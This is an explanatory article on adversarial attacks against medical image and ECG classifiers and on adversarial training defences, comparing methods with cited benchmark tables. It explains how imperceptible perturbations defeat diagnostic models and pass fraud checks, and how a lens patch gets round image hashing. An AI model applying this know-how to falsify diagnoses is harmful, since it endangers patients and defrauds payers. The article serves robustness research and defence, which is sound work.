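# Adversarial Training for Medical AI Models: Robustness Gains, Limits and Computing Cost

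## Adversarial attacks on medical models and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. Developers alter training inputs so that the model gets them wrong, then train it to answer correctly. The method originated in computer vision. Medical researchers adopted it after finding that small changes to retinal photographs, skin lesion images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, too slight for a clinician to notice, can flip the output of the networks that analyze them, as happens with other deep neural networks.

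An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the altered input as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the change. They require that the model's answer for x + δ differ from the correct label and that the distance between x and x + δ not exceed a limit, ε, called the perturbation budget. Without this limit, the definition would include trivial changes, such as pasting a picture of a diseased eye over a picture of a healthy one.

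Screening programmes use photographs of the back of the eye, called fundus images, to look for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that decided whether a patient's retinopathy was severe enough to refer. It was right on 91.0% of test images. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in several small steps to increase the model's error and clips the total change to a set limit after each step. Twenty steps per image reduced accuracy to 0.00%, and the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals.

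Models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) can be attacked in the same way, though the signal is one-dimensional. Electrodes on the skin record the heart's voltage hundreds of times a second, and the model receives these readings as a list of numbers. An attacker adds a tiny amount to some of them and subtracts it from others. The spikes and the gaps between them stay where they were, so a cardiologist still sees a normal rhythm while the model reports an arrhythmia. The review *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram* lists such changes among the open problems of automated ECG reading and describes them as typically imperceptible.

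### Who would do it, and what they would have to reach

The most commonly cited motive is money. In the United States, what an insurer pays depends on the diagnosis, and Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an insurer pays for skin surgery only when a model confirms the lesion, so a dermatologist paid per procedure adds noise to borderline images until the model agrees. In another, an insurer that must cover eye surgery whenever a model confirms retinopathy alters images of mild cases so that the model does not confirm it. A drug company could also alter the scans in its own trial if a regulator let a model measure the tumours. Dong and colleagues add terrorism and unfair competition as motives for sabotage, where the wrong diagnosis is itself the aim.

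Finlayson and colleagues point out that an insurer can catch a fraudster who submits somebody else's scan by comparing it with the patient's earlier images, because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An adversarial example passes that check because it is still an image of the right patient. *Jekyll* (2021), a paper on medical fraud with generative models, proposes visible changes that mislead the clinician as well as the software. These changes exceed any small perturbation budget, and adversarial training is not designed to defend against them.

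The attack on the fundus classifier requires editing the stored image before it reaches the model. This is easier for insiders, such as the clinic that submits the image, the company that runs the trial or the insurer that processes the claim. Finlayson and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't involve training, in which the imaging device stores a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every image at capture so that an auditor can detect later edits. An attacker can get round this by sticking a patterned patch on the camera lens, which alters the image before the device computes the hash.

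The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the error responds to a tiny change in each input value. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another whose weights they do not know. In a physical attack, the attacker acts on the body, sensor, cable, lens or surroundings without editing the stored data.

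Papers differ in what they call a black-box attack. Finlayson and colleagues use "black box" for their transfer attacks, while Dong and colleagues call transfer attacks "no-box" and use "black-box" for attacks in which the attacker can send the target model inputs and see its outputs. A white-box attack on a hospital system is more plausible than it may sound, because most medical image models start from one of a few public networks. White-box accuracy is also the better measure of a defence, since it does not depend on the attacker's ignorance of the model.

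Hospitals may not know how well their models would withstand adversarial attacks. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, writes that clinical models go into use without formal adversarial testing and that most deployment teams lack the statistical expertise, software or time for it. This is a premise of the preprint, not a finding, but it is consistent with the scarcity of published tests on deployed products.

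### The perturbation budget

A budget needs a way of measuring the size of a change, and two are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel but lets the attacker alter all of them, whereas an L2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels, which the attacker can spread over the image or concentrate in a few places.

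Most of the medical imaging results use L∞, with budgets written as fractions such as 4/255. The denominator is 255 because an 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Feedback on a Publicly Distributed Image Database* (Decencière, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes one such collection, Messidor, a public set of 1,200 fundus photographs with 8 bits per colour plane. Developers commonly divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 4/255 then lets the attacker change each red, green and blue value by up to four levels, about 1.6% of the full range, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 116 to 124.

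Unlike an L∞ budget, an L2 budget lets the attacker make a large change to a few values or a small change to many. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. With an L2 budget of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker could take a single value from zero to full brightness, or change all 150,528 by about two thirds of one brightness level (1/255) each. Changing every value by the full L∞ budget of 4/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of about 6.1. The same ε therefore allows very different changes under the two norms, and a robustness figure cannot be interpreted unless the norm is given.

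How much a perturbation budget lets an attacker change an image also depends on how the pixel values are scaled. Finlayson and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.02, which is about five levels in an 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about two and a half if they run from −1 to 1.

Two ECG papers that report the same perturbation budget ε may describe quite different attacks, because an ECG has no fixed range like 0 to 255 and each research group rescales its recordings in its own way. This is a more serious problem for signals than for images. If the model receives millivolts, an L∞ budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change each sample by up to 10 microvolts, which is a tenth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper. The same budget allows 30 microvolts if the developer has rescaled a 3-millivolt range to the interval from 0 to 1, and 2 microvolts if the developer has divided each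 recording by its own standard deviation and that happens to be 0.2 millivolts. Dividing by the standard deviation also allows larger changes in volts for patients whose signals are larger. With a fixed L2 budget, making the recording ten times as long reduces the change available to each sample by a factor of about three, if the change is spread evenly.

### Undefended models under attack

Dong and colleagues provide a baseline for judging defences. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, on 960 Messidor photographs, leaving 240 for testing. Its clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) was 71.3% when sorting images into two classes. Its robust accuracy (accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget) depended on both the attack and the budget. All four attacks below use the L∞ norm.

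| Budget | FGSM | PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 47.1% | 21.3% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| 2/255 | 38.8% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| 4/255 | 27.9% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | 24.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, while PGD takes many. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, without using its gradients. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks that needs no hand-tuning, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set. At 4/255, the network classified four of the 240 images correctly under PGD and none under AutoAttack.

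The other undefended models in the survey did little better. On skin-lesion photographs, a two-class ResNet-18 fell from 64.9% to 8.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Size alone did not protect a much larger network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, which fell from 63.7% to 0.0% under PGD at 8/255 on the harder task of telling Messidor's four grades apart. Models that outline a structure instead of naming a disease also failed. Researchers score these with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted outline matches the true one and 0 when the two do not overlap. For lung outlines on chest X-rays, an attack aimed directly at the Dice score lowered it from 0.988 to 0.391 at 4/255.

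### Reading a robustness figure

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might make the model misclassify more images. In the survey's skin-lesion results, Dong and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255, and an undefended network's accuracy under PGD rose from 12.5% to 12.8%. The true worst-case accuracy cannot rise, because every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. AutoAttack at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 1.6%, so PGD alone overestimated the network's robustness by at least eleven percentage points. Researchers stop at PGD anyway, partly because it is faster. In the survey's measurements on Messidor, AutoAttack took 739 seconds and PGD took 23.

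Weak attacks are most misleading when the defence itself causes the weakness. For example, if a developer adds a rounding step before the network, the gradient of that step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to work out how to change the image. Measured accuracy under attack is then high, even though the images that fool the model still exist. This apparent robustness, which arises because the gradients mislead the attack, is called gradient masking. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner quickly broke a series of promising defences of this kind.

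One check for gradient masking is to run an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack. If it does better than PGD, PGD is not working properly. In the table, this happens at a budget of 1/255, where Square Attack reduces accuracy to 13.3% and PGD only to 21.3%. Masking is an unlikely cause in a plain network with no defence. The step size is a more likely one, because Dong and colleagues ran PGD with steps of 1/255, so each step was as large as the entire budget. If the same gap appeared in a model with a new defence, masking would be the first explanation to suspect.

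Clean accuracy should be reported alongside robust accuracy, because a defence can raise one by lowering the other. Papers should also report the accuracy of a constant classifier, which ignores the image and always gives the most common answer, but they often omit it. Because this classifier's output does not depend on the input, its clean and robust accuracy are the same at every attack budget, including under AutoAttack. *CANet* (2019), a paper on a network that grades diabetic eye disease, reports that of the 1,200 Messidor images, 546 have grade 0, 153 grade 1, 247 grade 2 and 254 grade 3. If the two-class task sets grades 0 and 1 against grades 2 and 3, the constant classifier scores 58.3%. If the task separates grade 0 from all other grades, it scores 54.5%. On all four grades, it scores 45.5%.

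The survey's undefended ResNet-18 scores 71.3% on the two-class task, only 13 to 17 points above a model that gives the same answer for every image. Its four-grade version scores 50.0%, less than five points above the same kind of baseline. CANet, a stronger model for these eye photographs, reached 92.6% on a two-class version of the task. With 240 test images, an accuracy near 71% has a sampling error of about six points either way, so small differences between defences on this benchmark mean little. A defended model with a robust accuracy of 50% on the two-class task would be less accurate under attack than a model that always gives the same answer.

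### Sensitivity and AUC

Accuracy can also be misleading in medicine because healthy patients usually outnumber sick ones. If four in five lesions are benign, a classifier that labels every lesion benign is 80% accurate but misses every melanoma. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it identifies as diseased, is zero. Specificity is the share of healthy patients a model identifies as healthy.

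Accuracy depends on where the developer sets the threshold for calling a case positive, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what a model gets by giving every patient the same score. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a melanoma model with an accuracy of 87.5% but an AUC of only 0.744, which is the better guide to how well the model tells melanomas from moles.

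An attack can push the AUC below 0.5 by lowering the scores of diseased cases and raising those of healthy ones. PGD at 4/255 reduced the melanoma model's accuracy to 0.0% and its AUC to 0.000, which means that the model ranked every healthy case above every diseased one. On chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, Dong and colleagues found that the AUC of an undefended ResNet-18 fell from 0.710 to 0.233 at a budget of 1/255. A defended model whose AUC under attack is below 0.5 ranks patients worse than the constant classifier, which has an AUC of 0.5.

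The attacks in these tests push every image towards the wrong answer, whether that is a false positive or a false negative. A real attacker usually wants only one of these. A dermatologist who bills by the procedure would want false positives, which lower specificity, while an insurer who wants fewer operations would want false negatives, which lower sensitivity. A model might resist the first attack well and the second badly, and a single robust accuracy figure would average the two. Sensitivity under attack is a more useful measure for a screening tool, where a false negative sends a sick patient home.

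## How adversarial training with projected gradient descent works

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Adversarial training reduces the loss on inputs that an attack has altered. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this practical with a one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD instead and wrote the aim as a single formula:

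min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss, y for the correct label of x, and E for the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget ε, that makes the loss as large as possible for the current weights. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep this largest loss small. If the largest loss for a given scan is small enough, no change within the budget can make the model misclassify it. Computing the maximum exactly for a large network would take too long, so training uses the worst change an attack finds.

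### The attack inside the training loop

FGSM, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, has this formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL for each pixel or signal sample, so every value moves up or down by the full budget. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear in the input. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a direction that raises the loss at the original input may no longer do so a short distance away.

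PGD takes smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The clip operation moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. For images, it also keeps every value in the valid range, usually 0 to 1. With an L2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, and shrinks the total change whenever its L2 norm exceeds ε.

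One pass of adversarial training over the data looks like this:

```
for each batch of inputs x with correct labels y:
    x' = x + random noise between -ε and +ε in every value
    repeat K times:
        g  = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to x'
        x' = x' + α · sign(g)
        clip x' to within ε of x, and to the valid range
    h = gradient of the batch's average L(θ, x', y) with respect to θ
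    θ = θ - learning rate · h
```

Each training step runs the attack with the weights fixed, then updates the weights using the resulting altered inputs. The developer then discards those inputs because they were made against the old weights. When the same scan comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point and works against the new weights. The altered scan keeps its original label, on the assumption that no change within the budget could alter the correct diagnosis.

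The worst change to an input depends on the weights, so updating the weights on x′ might not reduce the largest loss. Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction in which the largest loss falls. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for a real network under PGD. However, the loss on altered inputs fell steadily during their training runs, which suggests that the update works in practice.

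Random noise takes much less computation to generate than an attack, but training on it does little to protect a network against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, and training on FGSM images cut this to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Random changes push the output up about as often as down, so their effects mostly cancel out, whereas an attack chooses changes that all push the output in the same direction.

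Developers also differ on whether to include clean inputs in the loss. Mądry and colleagues train only on altered inputs, while Goodfellow and colleagues give clean and altered inputs equal weight. *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the mixed form as the mainstream approach.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a model reads two signal values, which may be negative, and computes the score w·x with weights w = (1, 4). A positive score means "diseased". A diseased patient has x = (0.9, 0.1), so the score is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and the model is right. The attacker has a budget of 0.3 per value and a step size of 0.2, and for simplicity starts from x itself.

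Both weights are positive, so lowering either value lowers the score. The first step gives (0.7, −0.1), with a score of 0.3. Another step would give (0.5, −0.3), but both values would then be 0.4 from where they started. Clipping returns them to (0.6, −0.2). The score is then 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the model now classifies the patient as healthy.

No other change within the budget lowers the score more. For a linear model, the lowest score an attacker can reach on a positive case is w·x − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 1.3 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.2. FGSM reaches it in a single step of 0.3 because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

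If the second number gets no weight, so that w = (1, 0), the score on the clean input drops to 0.9, but the attacker can push it no lower than 0.6, and the model still classifies the input correctly. The table also shows the standard loss for a two-class model, log(1 + e^(−score)).

| Weights | Clean score | Worst score | Clean loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
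| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Ordinary training favors the weights (1, 4) because they give the lower loss on clean inputs, while adversarial training favors (1, 0) because they give the lower worst-case loss. The weight updates move the model in the same directions. An update on the clean input (0.9, 0.1) raises both weights. An update on the altered input (0.6, −0.2) raises the first weight and lowers the second, because the second number now has the wrong sign. If the second weight fell below zero, the attacker would instead raise the second number to 0.4, and the next update would raise the weight again, so the weight settles near zero.

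An attacker can flip a feature's sign only if the feature's size is smaller than the attack budget. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can flip the sign of the second number, which is 0.1, but not that of the first, which is 0.9.

With more inputs, smaller weights can cause the same failure. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an attacker can shift a linear score by up to ε times the average absolute weight times the number of inputs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget ε of 4/255 and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the attacker can shift the score by about 24.

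### Why clean accuracy can fall

The second number in the example was useful because it raised the score of a diseased patient. A model that ignores it has less information to use when nobody is attacking. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the resulting loss of accuracy can be unavoidable.

The proof uses an artificial task. Each case has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label, say, 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each of which is mostly noise but leans slightly towards the correct label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a lean of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their average gives the correct class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can reverse every lean, which makes the average wrong more than 99% of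 the time. The same change is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

For this task, Tsipras and colleagues showed that robust accuracy cannot exceed 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

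*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in this task does not always produce a proper adversarial example. If the strong feature of a positive case happens to point to the negative class, reversing the weak features makes the whole input point to the negative class, and it is debatable whether "positive" is still the right answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) objects on empirical grounds that images of different classes that lie very close together are too rare to show up in the test sets of standard image benchmarks. It concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and looks for the cause in current training methods.

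The proof shows that the trade-off exists for some tasks, but not that grading retinal photographs is one of them. Dong and colleagues cite work by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that networks use features that are predictive but fragile, so the mechanism is at least not confined to artificial data. The accuracy a developer gives up also depends on factors the developer can change.

Network size affects how much clean accuracy is lost in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training reduced the smaller network's clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4%, a loss of 13.3 points. It reduced the accuracy of a network with layers ten times as wide from 95.2% to 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 points. A boundary that stays far enough from every training image is more complicated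 than one that only separates the classes, and a small network may not be able to represent it. In their MNIST tests, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image.

Studies disagree on how the amount of training data changes the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy when training images were few, especially on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and reduced it as the training set grew. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, found a larger loss on about 900 knee MRI or chest CT scans than on 191,027 chest X-rays. One possible reason for the difference is that digits are easy to recognize from their broad shapes, which survive small changes, while findings on a scan may depend on finer detail. Hospitals with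 small datasets may therefore not see the benefit found with digits.

### Choosing the budget, the step size and the number of steps

The budget should cover changes a clinician would overlook, but not changes that remove the evidence for the diagnosis. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can darken a lesion by four brightness levels and lighten its surroundings by four. A lesion less than eight levels brighter than its surroundings can therefore vanish. Training the model to call such an image diseased teaches it to find disease where none is visible. Mądry and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the budget exceeds half the full brightness range and the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey.

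The step size, α, and the number of steps, K, have to be chosen together. A random start may be almost 2ε from the far edge of the budget, so the K steps should cover well over ε in total. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, which covers 0.4, and 7 steps of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which covers 14/255. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), a paper on medical images, sets the step size to a multiple of ε/K. Its comparison runs use 20 steps and a multiple of 4, so each step is a fifth of the budget.

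Very large steps make PGD a crude attack. A developer who trained with steps as large as the whole perturbation budget, like those in the Messidor tests at 1/255, would be training the model against a weak attack.

Running PGD for more steps produces more damaging changes to the input, but with diminishing returns. The wide CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% accurate under 20. Developers often train with about ten steps and test with more, because each extra step adds a forward and backward pass to every training batch.

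### Overfitting to the training attack

A model can learn to resist only the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255. It was 95.1% accurate on FGSM images, 90.3% on clean images and 0.0% under PGD. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a warning sign of this failure. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognize them, and because the direction of each change depends on the correct label, the network can infer the label from the change. The problem is milder at small budgets, because the loss is closer to linear and FGSM finds nearly the same changes as PGD.

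PGD starts from a random point and takes repeated steps, which makes its changes to the input more varied and harder for the model to memorize. Zhao, Mahmoud and Alwidian (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN-Based Model for Adversarial Training*, also recommend multi-step attacks, arguing that a model's final robustness depends on how close the training attack comes to the worst case.

PGD training can still produce a defence that works only within the budget used in training. The MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply when the test budget was slightly larger. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each one set every pixel below some brightness to zero, which erases small changes to dark pixels but not larger ones. This loses little information in handwritten digits, which are almost entirely black or white. In a chest X-ray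 the diagnosis depends on intermediate greys, so discarding them would remove information the network needs.

### TRADES and MART: changing the loss

Plain adversarial training offers no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a method called TRADES to provide one. They split a model's errors under attack into two groups: inputs it gets wrong even when clean, and inputs it gets right but which lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the answer changes. The loss has a term for each:

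L_TRADES = CE(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss, which TRADES computes on the clean input. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two lists of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. Zhang and colleagues state the method for a more general loss, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it with KL. The second term penalizes the model for changing its output under attack, whether or not that output is correct.

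TRADES also changes the attack, using PGD to search for the input whose output differs most from the clean output, rather than the one with the highest loss against the label. At the clean input, the two outputs are identical, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. TRADES therefore starts the search from the clean input plus a tiny amount of random noise.

The setting 1/λ determines how much the second term counts. In the worked example, the KL term is 0.24 for the weights (1, 4) and 0.01 for (1, 0). With 1/λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.26 for (1, 4) and 0.34 for (1, 0), so TRADES keeps the fragile feature. With 1/λ = 1, the totals are 0.48 and 0.35, and TRADES drops it. Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

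| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. Raising it without limit would produce a useless model, because a constant classifier, which gives the same output for every input, has a KL term of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues give a two-class example in which the classifier with perfect clean accuracy is always wrong under attack, while the constant classifier is right half the time with or without an attack. A developer who tuned 1/λ for robust accuracy alone would choose the constant classifier.

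TRADES applies the same weight to every training image. Wang and colleagues argued in 2020 that images the model already misclassifies should count for more, and designed MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) to do this. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the loss as:

L_MART = BCE(f(x′), y) + γ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Unlike TRADES, MART computes the classification term on the altered input. Its boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds a penalty to the usual loss for giving the most likely wrong class a high probability. In the weighting factor 1 − p_y(x), p_y(x) is the probability the model gives to the correct class on the clean image. An image with a probability of 0.95 has a factor of 0.05, while a misclassified image with a probability of 0.2 has a factor of 0.8, sixteen times as much. The original setting of γ is 6. MART's attack maximizes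 the ordinary cross-entropy, as in plain adversarial training. Xu and colleagues adapted this weighting to diagnostic models.

*A3T* (2022) instead attributes many misclassified images to training images of another class that lie right beside them, and it creates altered versions with a lower loss so that these images have less influence on the boundary. Which approach suits medical data probably depends on why the model gets an image wrong. Extra weight should help if the image shows a rare form of the disease, but it trains the model to repeat the error if the scan was labelled incorrectly.

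*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) replaced MART's weighting with one based on how hard each image is to attack, to test whether the exact weighting matters. The change had little effect.

### Giving each image its own budget

Plain adversarial training gives every image the same perturbation budget, ε. The IMA paper calls this a mistaken assumption because images lie at different distances from the decision boundary. Li and colleagues argue that a fixed budget pushes images near the boundary across it, and that training on these images distorts the boundary and reduces clean accuracy. They add that images far from the boundary could tolerate larger changes.

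Increasing-margin training gives each image a small starting budget and adjusts it after each pass through the data. The method runs PGD within the image's current budget. If the attack fails, the budget grows by a fixed amount. If it succeeds, the method searches between the last correctly classified step and the first misclassified one for a point on the decision boundary. It then sets the new budget halfway between the old budget and the distance to that point. No budget can exceed a set maximum.

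In the worked example with weights (1, 4), the boundary is 1.3 / 5 = 0.26 from the patient's input. A budget of 0.20 would grow because it is too small for the attack to succeed, while a budget of 0.30 would shrink to 0.28. The training loss combines clean images with altered images that lie on the boundary. It uses misclassified images only in their clean form, whereas MART gives misclassified images the most weight.

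The IMA paper argues that boundaries settle where the margins on both sides are as large as possible. This holds only if the altered images of two neighbouring classes are spread over their shared boundary in the same way, which may not be the case when one class is much rarer than the other, as disease usually is.

Li and colleagues instead adjust the budget within each batch. They compare how much the attack raises the loss on each image with the average increase for the batch. If an image's increase is 1.5 times the average, they cut its budget by half of ε, and if it is half the average, they raise the budget by the same amount.

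Both methods protect borderline cases least, because those images are closest to the decision boundary. This makes them weak against some kinds of fraud. The dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' scenario alters images of borderline lesions because their classification is the easiest to change.

### Separate batch normalization

Batch normalization layers rescale the values inside a network using their average and spread across the current batch, then apply a learned scale and shift. Altered images produce different averages and spreads from clean ones, so shared layers end up with settings that suit neither well. Han and colleagues used separate normalization layers for clean and altered batches and shared all other weights. They report no significant loss of AUC compared with ordinary training.

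They also compared the activity of different layers to see what each set does. The network's activity resembled that of an ordinarily trained network when it used the clean set and that of an adversarially trained network when it used the altered set. In the adversarially trained network, many successive layers carried much the same information.

This complicates use in a hospital, where the software must choose one set of layers without information on whether a scan has been altered. Always using the clean set may lose much of the robustness, while always using the other may lose the clean accuracy. A test of this design should therefore measure clean and robust accuracy with the same set of layers, against an attacker who knows which set is in use.

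### What the training guarantees

Developers can expect a model trained with PGD to resist gradient-based attacks of the same norm and budget. Experiments support this expectation, but there is no proof, because PGD may miss the worst change within the budget.

Mądry and colleagues offer evidence that changes much worse than those PGD finds are hard to find. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered closely with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, but they acknowledge that isolated, much worse changes may exist. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this: a larger TRADES network was 56.61% accurate under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% accurate under 1,000. However, running the same attack for more steps gives weaker evidence than running a different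 attack, because a flaw that makes PGD fail at 20 steps can also make it fail at 1,000.

Certified robustness replaces this evidence with a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no change within the budget can alter the model's answer. Models trained to allow such proofs have often been much less accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a network trained with a provable defence from 2018 had a clean accuracy of 27.07%, compared with 87.30% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

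## Measured robustness gains in medical imaging

Researchers have tested adversarial training on photographs of the eye and skin, X-rays, CT and MRI. It raises accuracy under attack in almost every test, often from near zero to 40% or more, but many of the defended classifiers still do worse under attack than one that gives every image the same label. The best results come from models that outline organs and from one network trained on skin lesions.

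### Eye and skin photographs

Dong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the Messidor fundus photographs and on ISIC 2017, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, using ordinary training, plain PGD training, TRADES, MART and helper-based adversarial training (HAT), with a budget of 8/255. HAT adds training images meant to stop the model from keeping an unnecessarily wide margin around each image. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

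| Task | Test budget | Ordinary | PGD | TRADES | MART | HAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, two classes | none | 71.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| | 4/255 | 0.0 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| | 8/255 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 25.4 | 49.2 | 20.0 |
| Eye, four grades | none | 50.0 | 46.7 | 44.6 | 42.5 | 46.7 |
| | 4/255 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 26.3 | 40.4 | 23.3 |
| | 8/255 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 36.7 | 1.7 |
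| Skin, two classes | none | 64.9 | 61.2 | 62.3 | 61.1 | 68.6 |
| | 4/255 | 8.4 | 48.4 | 41.5 | 49.7 | 44.1 |
| | 8/255 | 1.6 | 34.8 | 18.9 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| Skin, several classes | none | 60.0 | 52.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 | 57.1 |
| | 4/255 | 0.8 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 30.3 | 32.8 |
| | 8/255 | 0.1 | 20.9 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 12.5 |

On the two-class eye task, PGD training raised accuracy at 4/255 from 0.0% to 52.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points. A classifier that always predicts the same class scores 54.5% or 58.3% on Messidor, depending on how the grades are split. None of the four defended models reaches 54.5% at 4/255.

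The four-grade results are worse. On clean images, the PGD and HAT models score 46.7%, just above the constant classifier's 45.5%, and the TRADES and MART models score below the constant classifier. The 240 test images may contain a slightly different mix of grades, but a small difference would not make these models useful. The undefended network was only a few points better than the constant classifier, so adversarial training had little diagnostic ability to preserve.

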